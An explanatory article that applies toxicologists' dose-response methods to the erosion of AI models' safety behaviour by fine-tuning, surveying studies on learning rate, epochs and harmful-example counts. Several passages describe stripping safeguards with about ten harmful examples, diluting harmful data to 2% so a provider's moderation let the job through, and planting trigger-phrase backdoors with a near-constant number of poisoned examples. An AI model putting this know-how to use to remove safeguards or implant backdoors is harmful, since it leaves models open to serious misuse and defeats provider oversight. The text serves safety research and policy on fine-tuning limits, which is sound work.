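# Dose–response modelling of how fine-tuning erodes safety behaviour in AI models

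## Fine-tuning, safety behaviour and how toxicologists set limits

Fine-tuning means training a finished AI model further on new data. Companies use it to fit a general model to a narrower job, such as sorting insurance claims or answering customers in a house style. Developers train large language models before release to refuse requests for help with serious harm, but fine-tuning can weaken that refusal even when the new data look harmless. Toxicologists have long faced a similar problem in setting limits for substances that are useful or unavoidable but harmful in large enough amounts. They use dose–response modelling, which relates the size of a dose to the size of the harm. For fine-tuning, the dose is the amount of further training and the harm is the loss of safety behaviour.

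A company that lets customers fine-tune a model it hosts has to decide how much fine-tuning to allow. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, sets a minimum of 10 training examples and recommends starting with 50. The safety control it describes comes after training, when OpenAI tests each model in 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm instructions and advice on illicit acts, and blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail. OpenAI is winding this platform down and has closed it to new users, but other fine-tuning services face the same decision.

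Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model without going through a provider. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing how well such models keep their safeguards, distinguishes between developers who erode safeguards by accident while adapting a model for an ordinary purpose and people who set out to remove them. A limit that helps prevent accidental erosion may be useless against deliberate removal.

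### How safety behaviour gets into a model

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Training on a large amount of text makes the model fluent and knowledgeable but doesn't teach it to refuse harmful requests reliably, so developers add that behaviour afterwards.

The simplest way is supervised fine-tuning on prompts paired with model answers. Some of the prompts are harmful, and the answer paired with each of those is a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too much, writes the quantity that training minimises as

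L(θ) = −E [ Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ ; θ) ]

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the target answer, π is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to that token, and E is the average over the training set. The loss is small when the model gives every token of the target answer a high probability. Citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, the paper reports that making refusals about 5% of the training set is often enough to produce safe answers to about 95% of harmful prompts. *RISA* (2026), which covers the calibration of refusals, cites the same work for the finding that too much safety data makes a model refuse safe requests as well. Training a model to refuse therefore also has a dose–response relation, with refusal of safe requests as a side effect at high doses.

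Developers usually go further by training the model on comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to a prompt, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and training then pushes the first model towards answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers. OpenAI's older refusal training taught a model either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the prompt. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a reward, described in its paper *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, that penalises answers for breaking policy, more heavily for worse breaches, and otherwise favours helpfulness. A model trained this way may answer a dangerous question safely without refusing it, so counting refusals may understate its safety.

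None of these methods produces a fixed part of the model that fine-tuning leaves unchanged. A customer's supervised run minimises the same loss as the formula above, but on the customer's examples, and no term in it protects what the model learned before. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), which tries to score individual training examples for the damage they do, summarises research suggesting that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer and on sparse regions of the weights. It also notes that filters can catch openly harmful examples but tend to miss harmless-looking ones that degrade safety. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training refusal in three models. No method produced refusal that was spread beyond a few fragile components and still open to small corrections without reducing the model's general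 ability.

### What a fine-tuning run does

A run repeats one operation. The training program takes a few examples, called a batch, and computes the loss on them. It then works out the gradient, which is the direction in which each weight would have to move to lower that loss, and moves the weights a short way in that direction. That is one step. The learning rate sets how far the weights move, and in the plainest version the update is

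new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient.

Most current runs use an optimiser such as AdamW, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight, but the learning rate still controls the size of each step. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of safety in models that use tools, contains a small run with all its settings stated. Its purpose was to strengthen refusal, the reverse of the usual worry, though the mechanics are identical. The training set held 160 examples: 80 harmful requests paired with short refusals and 80 ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. The program processed two examples at a time and added up the gradients from four such batches before it changed any weights, so each step drew on 2 × 4 = 8 examples. One epoch therefore took 160 / 8 = 20 steps, and three epochs took 60. In general,

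steps = examples × epochs / examples per step.

Had the same run used 32 examples per step, the same data over the same three epochs would have given only 15 steps.

That run used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of the weight matrices. Full fine-tuning alters all the weights directly, which takes a great deal of memory for a large model. If W is an original matrix, the LoRA model uses W + (α/r)BA, where B and A are two thin matrices and r, the rank, is their narrow dimension. The run used a rank of 16 and α = 16, so the scaling factor was 1. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 16 have about 131,000 in total, less than 1% as many. This efficiency also has a drawback, as Hossain and colleagues count LoRA among the methods that have made it easier to strip safeguards from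 open models.

Training programs can save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during a run. OpenAI saves one at the end of each epoch and keeps the last three. A tester who measures safety at every checkpoint gets a rough dose–response series from a single run. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, training it on school mathematics problems with some harmful examples mixed in. The model's safety rate declined over successive epochs. Unlike separate cages of rats given different doses, the checkpoints are successive states of one model, so an accident early in the run can affect all of them. And where the learning rate falls over the course of training, the first checkpoint of a three-epoch run differs from the model produced by a complete one-epoch run.

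### Measuring safety loss

The standard test uses a fixed list of harmful requests, such as the widely reused AdvBench, which has 520. The tester puts each request to the model, decides whether each answer is harmful, and reports the share that are. This share is the harmful-response rate, which most papers call the attack success rate. Comparing this rate before and after fine-tuning gives the safety loss.

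Deciding whether an answer is harmful is the hard part. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers that probe models for harmful output. The papers often combined methods. Thirty-nine used a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, 35 used a general AI model as judge, 14 searched for stock refusal phrases and 13 used human annotators. Twenty-three did not define harm.

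They then applied eight automated evaluators to identical outputs. On the same 520 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, one classifier put the harmful-response rate at 1.9% and another at 7.7%. A human annotator, working alone from a written guideline, put it at 5.0%. The gap between the classifiers partly reflects different definitions of harm, since the higher-scoring one has no category for misinformation. That classifier also wrongly flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The rate also depended on the cutoff. Among answers that an AI judge scored from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above as harmful gave 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Toxicologists often base a limit on a 5% or 10% rise in harm, and two evaluators here differ by 5.8 percentage points before any fine-tuning.

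It is tempting to reply that a judge's bias cancels out when one measurement is subtracted from another. Only a constant offset does. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on 596 answers. A dedicated classifier caught 97% of the harmful ones. Three general models acting as judges caught between 6% and 65%. From the published figures it is possible to work out how each judge would register a change, using

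measured rise = (share of harmful answers caught − share of harmless answers wrongly flagged) × true rise.

In this illustrative calculation, the classifier wrongly flags about 16% of harmless answers, and a true rise of 10 percentage points would appear as about 8. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the general models, as the judge, the same rise would appear as less than 2 points. A laboratory using that judge could mistake a substantial safety loss for noise.

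The calculation assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for answers from before and after fine-tuning, but they may differ. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit based on 6,442 human-verified samples, found that judges overestimated the success of attacks, the opposite of the missed harm just described. This was partly because attacks can produce distorted text unlike the judges' training data. Fine-tuning also changes how a model writes, so people need to label a separate sample of the fine-tuned model's answers.

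A harmful-response rate also doesn't measure how useful the harmful answers are or how often the model refuses harmless requests. Hossain and colleagues score answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they are. They also check that the model has kept its general ability, because a model badly damaged by training can appear harmful while being of no practical help. Anthropic tests its Claude models on single harmful requests, on conversations of several turns and on harmless requests that touch sensitive subjects. Its Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused the harmless requests but handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models had, a difference that a single number would not have shown.

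### How toxicologists arrive at a limit

Toxicologists' limits rest on the idea that only the dose determines whether a thing is a poison. *Principles of Food Safety and Toxicological Risk Assessment* (Rivera‐González, Petrick and colleagues, 2026), a review written by scientists at food companies, traces this idea to the physician Paracelsus (1493–1541). The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set out a working procedure in *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993), and its outline is still in use.

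Assessors begin by choosing the harmful effect. A chemical may damage the liver at one dose and slow growth at another, and they take the effect that appears at the lowest dose, on the assumption that preventing it prevents the rest. Next comes an experiment with several dose groups and an untreated control group. EPA illustrates with an invented 90-day study in rats:

| Dose (mg per kg of body weight per day) | Finding | Label |
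|---|---|---|
| 0 | No adverse effects | Control |
| 1 | No significant difference from control | No effect observed |
| 5 | Weight gain down 2%; some liver measures raised | NOAEL |
| 25 | Weight gain down 20%; enlarged, fatty liver | LOAEL |

The no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) is the highest tested dose with no statistically or biologically significant harm. The lowest-observed-adverse-effect level (LOAEL) is the lowest tested dose at which harm appeared. In the example, the 2% drop in weight gain was statistically significant, but the assessors did not consider it biologically important, so 5 mg still counts as the NOAEL. Evaluators have to make the same judgement about a model whose harmful-response rate rises from 1% to 2%.

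Both levels must be doses that the experimenters tested, but a benchmark dose (BMD) need not be. Assessors fit a curve to all the results and read off the dose at which harm rises by a small amount fixed in advance, called the benchmark response. The lower confidence or credible bound on that dose is the BMDL. The Committee on Toxicity's *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* reports that regulators generally agree the method is worth having but still differ over how to fit the curve. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) recommended default benchmark responses of 10% for yes-or-no outcomes and 5% for continuous ones. Refusing or complying with a single request is a yes-or-no outcome, while a 0-to-1 harmfulness score is closer to a continuous one, so which default applies would depend on the choice of safety test.

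Assessors start from one of these doses, called the point of departure, and divide it by uncertainty factors, which allow for what the experiment did not test. The result is the reference dose, an estimate of the daily exposure that people, including sensitive groups, can probably tolerate for a lifetime without appreciable risk. EPA puts the uncertainty in such an estimate at perhaps a factor of ten. For the rat study, assessors apply three factors of 10, for differences among people, for the step from rats to people, and for the study's short duration. They multiply the combined factor of 1,000 by 0.8 because the study's groups of 250 animals were unusually large. The reference dose is then 5 / (1,000 × 0.8), or about 0.006 mg per kg per day.

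The last step is to compare the limit with actual exposure. If people take in 0.01 mg per kg per day, they exceed the reference dose. Another way to make the comparison is to calculate the margin of exposure, which is the point of departure divided by the estimated exposure. Here it is 5 / 0.01 = 500, which is below the 800 that the factors require. EPA leaves the decision on whether to ban the chemical to a risk manager, who weighs these results along with benefits, costs and the law. It also warns against treating every dose below the reference dose as safe and every dose above it as harmful.

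The procedure assumes a threshold, meaning a dose below which there is no effect. EPA assumes one for most kinds of poisoning, because the body can repair and compensate for damage up to a point. For many cancers it assumes none, since a few molecular events in one cell might be enough to cause one. A NOAEL does not prove that a threshold exists, because a small study can miss a small effect. Where assessors cannot justify a safe daily amount, they can report a margin of exposure instead. *Statement on the use and interpretation of the margin of exposure approach* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2025) gives EFSA's current interpretation for substances that can cause cancer by reacting directly with DNA. EFSA considers a margin of 10,000 or more to be of low concern, measured from the BMDL for a 10% rise in tumours in animals. This approach lets a regulator rank risks without declaring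 any dose harmless, which would be useful if fine-tuning has no threshold.

### Where the analogy may fail

Some of the differences favour the AI developer. A developer can fine-tune exact copies of a model at different doses and repeat the experiment, whereas a toxicologist cannot test a chemical on identical copies of a person. When the tested model is the one customers will use, the developer also does not need the factor of 10 that toxicologists apply when extrapolating from rats to people. The developer still does not know what data the next customer will use, so must extrapolate from one dataset to another.

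Even if a provider can easily test every finished model, as OpenAI does, there are still reasons to limit the dose. One is that a test reveals only the behaviour its requests bring out. Hossain and colleagues describe training data built to get past a provider's filters, including data that plant hidden behaviours in a model. Another reason is that nobody can run the final test on an open-weight model after a stranger has downloaded it.

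Toxicologists can use estimates of typical intake because the people exposed to a chemical are normally not trying to be poisoned. Someone fine-tuning a model, however, may want to remove its safeguards, and will then choose the data, learning rate and number of steps that do the most damage. Hossain and colleagues simulate such an attacker by running 40 trials of different settings for each pairing of attack and model, then reporting the most harmful result that leaves the model's abilities largely intact. A curve fitted to ordinary customers' runs does not set an upper limit on the harm such a search will find.

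The biological argument for thresholds does not apply to models either. A rat's liver clears a toxin between doses, but a model's weights do not recover between training steps. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* cites work on an "elasticity" effect, in which fine-tuning makes models regress quickly because the original pretraining data dominate. If that is right, fine-tuning tends to move a model away from its safety training. A threshold might still exist for some other reason, but establishing it would require experiments on models.

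Fine-tuning also lacks a common unit of dose. Toxicologists have a similar problem, because the dose an animal swallows, the dose it absorbs and the dose that reaches the target organ are different quantities. EPA lists this among the difficulties of the field, but toxicologists can at least use milligrams per kilogram as a common scale. The 60-step run described earlier could be recorded as 160 examples, 480 presentations of an example or 60 steps. It could also be recorded as learning rate times steps. Multiplying the peak rate of 0.0002 by 60 steps gives 0.012, but the rate climbed over the first five steps and then fell in a straight line, so adding up the rates actually used gives about 0.006. A provider that capped the training set at 160 examples would have limited only the first of these figures. The customer could still ask for thirty epochs, which is 600 steps, or multiply the learning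 rate by ten.

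## The 2023 experiments on learning rate, batch size and epochs

Researchers who study safety loss usually start from the experiments in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat. They could reach GPT-3.5 Turbo only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the number of epochs was the one training setting they controlled. Llama-2-7b-Chat was an open-weight model from Meta, so they could choose every setting. Both models are long out of date, and the percentages the team reported don't predict what a 2026 model would do. The experiments are still useful because the team varied the dose in several ways and published the result of each run.

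To measure harm, the researchers assembled 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories based on OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The harmful-response rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

### Ten harmful examples

The team first trained both models for five epochs on 10, 50 or 100 openly harmful examples, each pairing a harmful request with a compliant answer. None of the examples appeared in the test.

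| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The smallest Llama run processed all ten examples at once, so five epochs took five steps. The GPT-3.5 run cost less than 20 cents.

In toxicologists' terms, ten examples is the LOAEL for both models. There is no NOAEL, because every tested dose did harm. The results don't give a usable benchmark dose either, because nobody measured anything between zero and ten examples, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on the choice of curve. A straight line from zero to the ten-example result puts a rise of 10 percentage points at about two examples for Llama and about one for GPT-3.5, while an S-shaped curve through the same points could put it at seven or eight. Ten is the smallest training set that OpenAI's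 guide accepts, so a provider could not have prevented this damage by lowering a cap on examples.

A second experiment came closer to a proper dose–response series. The team wrote ten examples with no harmful content that trained the model to put obedience first. GPT-3.5's harmful-response rate rose from zero to 7.3% after three epochs, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. Interpolating between the three- and five-epoch results on a log-odds scale puts a 10% rate at about 3.2 epochs, though this figure is again only an illustration. Three epochs on the same examples raised Llama's rate to 54.2%, so a limit based on GPT-3.5 would not have protected Llama.

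In *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the team argued that a fine-tuning service brings the risks of a closed model closer to those of an open one, and that policymakers should concentrate on how people use the resulting models.

### Eight runs on the same ordinary data

Deliberate attacks don't predict accidental damage well, so the team also trained the models on ordinary data. Alpaca is a public collection of about 52,000 general instructions with answers written by an older OpenAI model. The team removed 1,902 examples that touched on safety and trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on the remaining 50,100 or so for one epoch, with two learning rates and four batch sizes. The rates in the table are the team's measurements, while the steps and products are illustrative calculations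 that assume a constant learning rate.

| Learning rate | Examples per step | Steps | Learning rate × steps | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 16 | 3,131 | 0.063 | 23.6% |
| 0.00002 | 32 | 1,566 | 0.031 | 20.6% |
| 0.00002 | 64 | 783 | 0.016 | 15.8% |
| 0.00002 | 128 | 391 | 0.008 | 16.1% |
| 0.00005 | 16 | 3,131 | 0.157 | 46.4% |
| 0.00005 | 32 | 1,566 | 0.078 | 37.9% |
| 0.00005 | 64 | 783 | 0.039 | 31.5% |
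| 0.00005 | 128 | 391 | 0.020 | 34.2% |

The model had a rate of 0.3% before fine-tuning and 16.1% afterwards, even with Meta's recommended settings of the lower learning rate and a batch size of 128.

All eight models saw the same examples once, so their doses were identical when measured in examples, epochs or tokens. Yet the highest rate is almost three times the lowest. A useful measure of dose therefore has to include the learning rate and the number of steps.

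### Haber's rule

Toxicologists face a similar choice with poisonous gases, where harm depends on both concentration and exposure time. In the early 1900s the German chemist Fritz Haber proposed multiplying the two. Under Haber's rule, exposures with the same product do the same harm, so doubling the concentration halves the time needed to cause it. The US National Research Council's *Standing Operating Procedures for Developing Acute Exposure Guideline Levels for Hazardous Chemicals* (2001) gives an example in which 12 parts per million for 15 minutes, a product of 180, yields limits of 6 parts per million for 30 minutes and 3 for an hour.

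For fine-tuning, the learning rate can stand in for concentration and the number of steps for time. There is a mathematical reason to expect Haber's rule to hold. In symbols, the basic update to the weights w is

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η g(wₖ),

where η is the learning rate, k counts the steps and g is the gradient. Dividing the change in the weights by η leaves −g(wₖ). If η becomes very small, and t = η × k measures progress, the separate steps merge into a smooth path that obeys

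dw/dt = −g(w).

Mathematicians call this gradient flow. The learning rate enters the equation only through t, so two runs with the same product of learning rate and steps should end at the same weights. For example, the approximation is close for a single weight whose gradient equals its own value. If the weight starts at 1, ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1 bring it to 0.349 and a hundred steps at 0.01 bring it to 0.366, while gradient flow brings it to 0.368.

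The Alpaca runs don't follow the rule. At the higher learning rate with 128 examples per step, the product was 0.020 and the rate was 34.2%, or 113 of the 330 answers. At the lower learning rate with 16 examples per step, the product was more than three times as large, but the rate was 23.6%, or 78 answers. Rates also differed between runs with similar products. A product of 0.016 at the lower learning rate gave 15.8%, less than half the 34.2% from 0.020 at the higher one. Every run at the higher learning rate did more harm than every run at the lower one.

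### Fitting a toxic load

Many gases break Haber's rule too. The National Research Council cites a 1986 analysis by ten Berge and colleagues, who found that lethal exposures to certain chemicals fitted a more general formula:

Cⁿ × t = k.

C is the concentration, t is the time, k is a constant for a given level of harm, and the exponent n differs from one chemical to another. Toxicologists call the left-hand side the toxic load. When n = 1, the equation reduces to Haber's rule. When n is greater than 1, a short exposure to a strong dose does more harm than a long exposure to a weak one with the same product of C and t. For the chemical in the worked example, n was 0.84 in rats and 0.80 in dogs, and the assessors treated both values as 1.

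The same formula can be fitted to the eight Alpaca runs, using

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × ln(ηⁿ × steps).

Here p is the harmful-response rate, and a, b and n are the numbers to estimate. This is a log-logistic curve, a standard shape in toxicology. In this illustrative calculation, ordinary least squares on all eight runs gives n = 4.0 and b = 0.26. Using only the smallest and largest batch sizes gives n = 4.7. That would be high for an inhaled chemical, for which most measured values of n are below 3.5.

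Doubling the learning rate roughly doubled the odds of a harmful answer, while doubling the number of steps raised them by about a fifth. This difference matters when assessors extrapolate from short exposures to long ones. *Extrapolating from acute to chronic toxicity in vitro* gives the example of moving from a 90-day study to a two-year one. Under Haber's rule, the point of departure falls by a factor of eight. With an exponent of n = 4 on the learning rate, a training run eight times as long would need a learning rate only 1.7 times lower. A provider worried about accidental damage would then gain more from limiting the learning rate than from limiting the length of the run. This exponent is different from the fourth-power law that some theorists have proposed for the length of training.

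The estimate of n is rough. Chance variation in the 330 answers alone gives a 95% interval of about 2.6 to 7.3, and the team ran each combination only once. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) show how much repeated runs can differ in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They trained a small Llama model five times with identical data and settings, changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. After four epochs, the harmful-response rate ranged from 73% to 82%. That spread could account for most of the 10.6-point gap in the first comparison above. It is much less likely to explain why the higher learning rate did more harm at all four batch sizes, by 16 to 23 points.

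Using only two learning rates is a more serious weakness. If n is 4, raising the rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 has the same effect as taking 39 times as many steps, but the steps varied only eightfold, so the estimate relies on extending a shallow trend well beyond the data. *Kinetic interpretation of log-logistic dose-time response curves* gives a quite different formula, a version of Haber's rule that subtracts a threshold concentration before raising the remainder to a power. With a threshold learning rate of about 0.000019 and a power of 1, it reproduces the fitted curve exactly, so it fits the data equally well. Runs at a third learning rate would help distinguish the two formulas.

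Batch size also affects how noisy each step is. A gradient averaged over 16 examples is noisier than one averaged over 128, so the runs with more steps also took noisier ones. Noise alone could push n above 1. With AdamW, the optimiser the team used, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step. If those moves were in random directions, they would partly cancel, and the distance travelled would grow with the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps, which corresponds to n = 2. A cleaner experiment would keep the batch size fixed and stop the runs at different points.

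A learning rate also doesn't carry over from one training method to another. Qi and colleagues trained Llama on Alpaca with LoRA, using a learning rate of 0.0001 and 16 examples per step. Their full fine-tuning run used the same batch size and a learning rate of 0.00002. The product of learning rate and steps was five times as large for LoRA as for full fine-tuning, but the harmful-response rates were close, at 25.2% and 23.6%. A provider would therefore need a separate limit for each method.

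### Whether poor settings explain the loss

If high learning rates and small batches cause much of the damage, careful settings might prevent most of it, as Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*. They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions and answers written by Databricks employees. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches over which they summed gradients before each step, and trained for longer where learning was slower. The best settings cut the harmful-response rate on AdvBench from 15.96% to 4.62% after training on Dolly, and from 18.46% to 8.08% after Alpaca. Scores on a test of general helpfulness rose slightly for Dolly and fell slightly for Alpaca.

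Kim and colleagues' default run makes their improvement look larger than it would be for someone who already followed Meta's advice. It used 8 examples on each of two processors, or 16 per step. Qi and colleagues had trained the same model on nearly the same Alpaca data at the same learning rate, but with 128 examples per step. Their fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 5.2% of AdvBench requests, below the 8.08% that Kim and colleagues reached by tuning. Both teams counted an answer as harmful if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. When Qi and colleagues tested their fine-tuned model on their own 330 requests and had GPT-4 judge the answers, the rate was 16.1%. Good settings reduce the loss of safety, but how much loss remains depends heavily on the test.

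On WildJailbreak, a harder test whose prompts are designed to get around a model's refusals, the best settings reduced Llama's harmful-response rate after fine-tuning on Dolly only from 57.5% to 48.9%. Two other small models improved much more on AdvBench, from 63.5% to 13.3% and from 49.0% to 18.3%, but neither rate came close to zero. The training data also matter. After fine-tuning at ordinary settings on 50,000 examples from a third dataset, ORCA, the harmful-response rate was 0.19%.

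*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that adjusting training settings can eliminate the loss of safety. It analyses training that keeps the weights close to those of the original safe model. The amount of safety a developer must give up for a gain in ability depends on how sensitive the model is to small changes in those original weights. Settings that limit how far the weights move help, but a task that requires a larger change may still damage safety.

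Kim and colleagues found some evidence that safety depends on how far fine-tuning moves a model's weights. Across their fine-tuned models, the harmful-response rate rose with the size of the change. They also added random noise to a model's weights without training it. At a certain level of noise the model stopped refusing, while its general ability declined only slowly. This fits earlier work, cited in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, that describes aligned models as being in a "safe basin", a region of weights within which they remain safe. If the number of training examples is like the dose a patient swallows, the distance the weights move is like the dose that reaches the target organ. A provider could measure that distance after any run, although two changes of the same size in different directions may not do equal harm.

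### When more epochs do less harm

Qi and colleagues found cases where more training did not do more harm, contrary to what a toxic load with a positive exponent assumes. GPT-3.5's harmful-response rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after one epoch on Alpaca, but was 27.3% after three epochs and 23.0% after five. Llama's rates after one, three and five epochs were 16.1%, 16.7% and 13.0%. The team suggested that overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely, had made the models worse at everything, including answering harmful requests.

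Others have found different patterns. Fraser and colleagues trained two small open models on Alpaca and Dolly for five epochs, with five random seeds for each combination. The harmful-response rate rose or stayed level after the first epoch. Kim and colleagues found that the pattern depended on the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.00005, the harmful-response rate stayed high however long they trained, but at a lower learning rate it fell from 15.56% to 8.56% over successive epochs. The model's general helpfulness held up, so overfitting does not obviously explain the fall.

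Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues made the broadest comparison in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (June 2026). They trained four open models on five ordinary datasets with four LoRA configurations, for a total of 80 runs of five epochs each. They tested the models with 1,840 harmful requests from several benchmarks. On the four datasets with checkable answers, harm generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell. Both 8-billion-weight models finished close to where they had started. A 4-billion-weight Qwen model, which began with a high harm rate of 27%, generally ended up safer. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, became more harmful on average.

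Part of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Fraser and colleagues used a judge to assess whether the model fulfilled the request. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, relied mainly on a judge to assess whether the answer was harmful, but ran both judges on the models they had trained on Alpaca. For Llama-3.2-1B, harm fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose overall, which is possible because a model can comply with a request and still give a harmless answer. The choice of requests also affected the results. After training on school mathematics, the larger Llama model looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another.

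Some of the apparent harm was a loss of ability. Two of the datasets trained models to answer with a single letter or word, and some models then answered harmful requests the same way. The automatic judge flagged many of these replies as unsafe. For one Qwen model trained on multiple-choice science questions, the measured rate of unsafe replies reached 49%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether answers are coherent whenever researchers measure safety. They also argue that researchers should choose training settings by how well the model learns its intended task. Accuracy was generally highest after the final epoch, so a customer would probably deploy that version, and much of the early harm had often disappeared by then.

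Harm can follow a similar curve as the number of examples increases. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that harm from selected ordinary data peaked at 50 to 100 examples and then declined, possibly because larger selections included more examples with little effect on safety.

A cap on epochs works only if runs below the cap do no more harm than a run at the cap. For GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on Alpaca, a one-epoch cap would have allowed the most harmful of the three tested doses and forbidden the other two. The same problem affects the NOAEL, the highest tested dose with no observed harm. If a model's harmful-response rate rises after one epoch but is back at its starting level after five, the NOAEL is five epochs, which is above the LOAEL, the lowest tested dose with observed harm. Toxicologists normally expect the NOAEL to be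 below the LOAEL.

Requiring a minimum number of epochs would not solve the problem. In the experiment with 100 openly harmful examples, Qi and colleagues found that the damage depended little on the number of epochs, so longer training offers no protection against deliberate misuse. Ordinary customers could still end up with the more harmful version, because OpenAI's service keeps the last three checkpoints and someone who paid for three epochs could deploy the model as it stood after the first.

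A benchmark dose would have to come from the part of the curve where harm is still rising. For GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on Alpaca, harm had risen by 26 percentage points at the first measurement, after a full epoch. To find the dose that causes a rise of 5 or 10 points, experimenters would need to test checkpoints within that first epoch. They would also need to test well beyond it and judge each permitted dose by the worst checkpoint up to that dose, because the last checkpoint may be safer than earlier ones.

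## Whether the number or the percentage of harmful examples matters

Toxicologists distinguish between the amount of a substance and its concentration. The effect of alcohol depends mostly on the amount. Half a litre of beer and two small measures of spirits each contain about 20 grams of alcohol and affect a drinker in much the same way, so adding water to a drink changes its effect little. Concentration matters more for acetic acid. Vinegar is about 5% acetic acid and safe to eat, but the same quantity of nearly pure acid burns the skin unless it is diluted.

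If a fine-tuning service accepts every file in which its filter flags no more than 1% of the examples as harmful, it assumes that the effect of harmful examples depends on their percentage, not their number. A file of 1,000 examples may then hold 10 harmful ones, and a file of 100,000 may hold 1,000. If the number matters, the larger file carries a hundred times the dose but passes the same check. Qi and colleagues' runs showed that even ten harmful examples can be enough to erode a model's safety behaviour.

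OpenAI's checks on fine-tuning data appeared to depend on the percentage of harmful examples in one experiment. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tried to fine-tune GPT-4o on harmful examples that they had reworded to make refusal less likely. OpenAI's moderation system blocked the job when the file held only those examples, but allowed it when they made up 2% of an otherwise harmless file. Both files probably contained 100 harmful examples, since that was the size of the team's harmful set and is 2% of its usual 5,000-example file. The model refused 94% of harmful test requests with the same rewording before fine-tuning and 4% afterwards.

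### A near-constant number

The main evidence that the number matters comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The paper studies backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger, in this case a fixed phrase.

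The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on files containing three kinds of example: harmful requests with the trigger, paired with harmful answers; an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals; and ordinary instructions. The team varied the number of triggered examples and increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Each run made one pass through the file, with 32 examples per step and a constant learning rate of 0.00005. The team plotted the median of five runs for each combination.

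Success, meaning compliance with a harmful request that contained the trigger, depended almost entirely on the number of triggered examples. The team fitted this formula to the results:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^h)

Here n is the number of examples in the file and h is the number of triggered ones. As h grows, 0.86^h shrinks towards zero, so n is raised to a power close to zero and its size hardly matters. An illustrative calculation from the formula gives these success rates:

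| Triggered examples | File of 1,000 | File of 10,000 | File of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

Reaching a 50% success rate takes about 17 triggered examples in a file of 1,000 and about 20 in a file of 100,000, so the percentage required falls from 1.7% to 0.02%. Dilution does weaken the effect when there are fewer triggered examples. Ten have about a third as much effect in the largest file as in the smallest.

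The team repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. File size again made little difference, although GPT-3.5 needed more triggered examples than Llama. In a separate test, where the trigger made GPT-3.5 answer in German instead of English, between 50 and 90 triggered examples were enough for a success rate above 80% in files of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The published formula for that test puts the 80% point at only 32 to 37 examples, perhaps because its constants were rounded. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit equally well. The formulas are more reliable for showing that file size matters little than for calculating exact doses.

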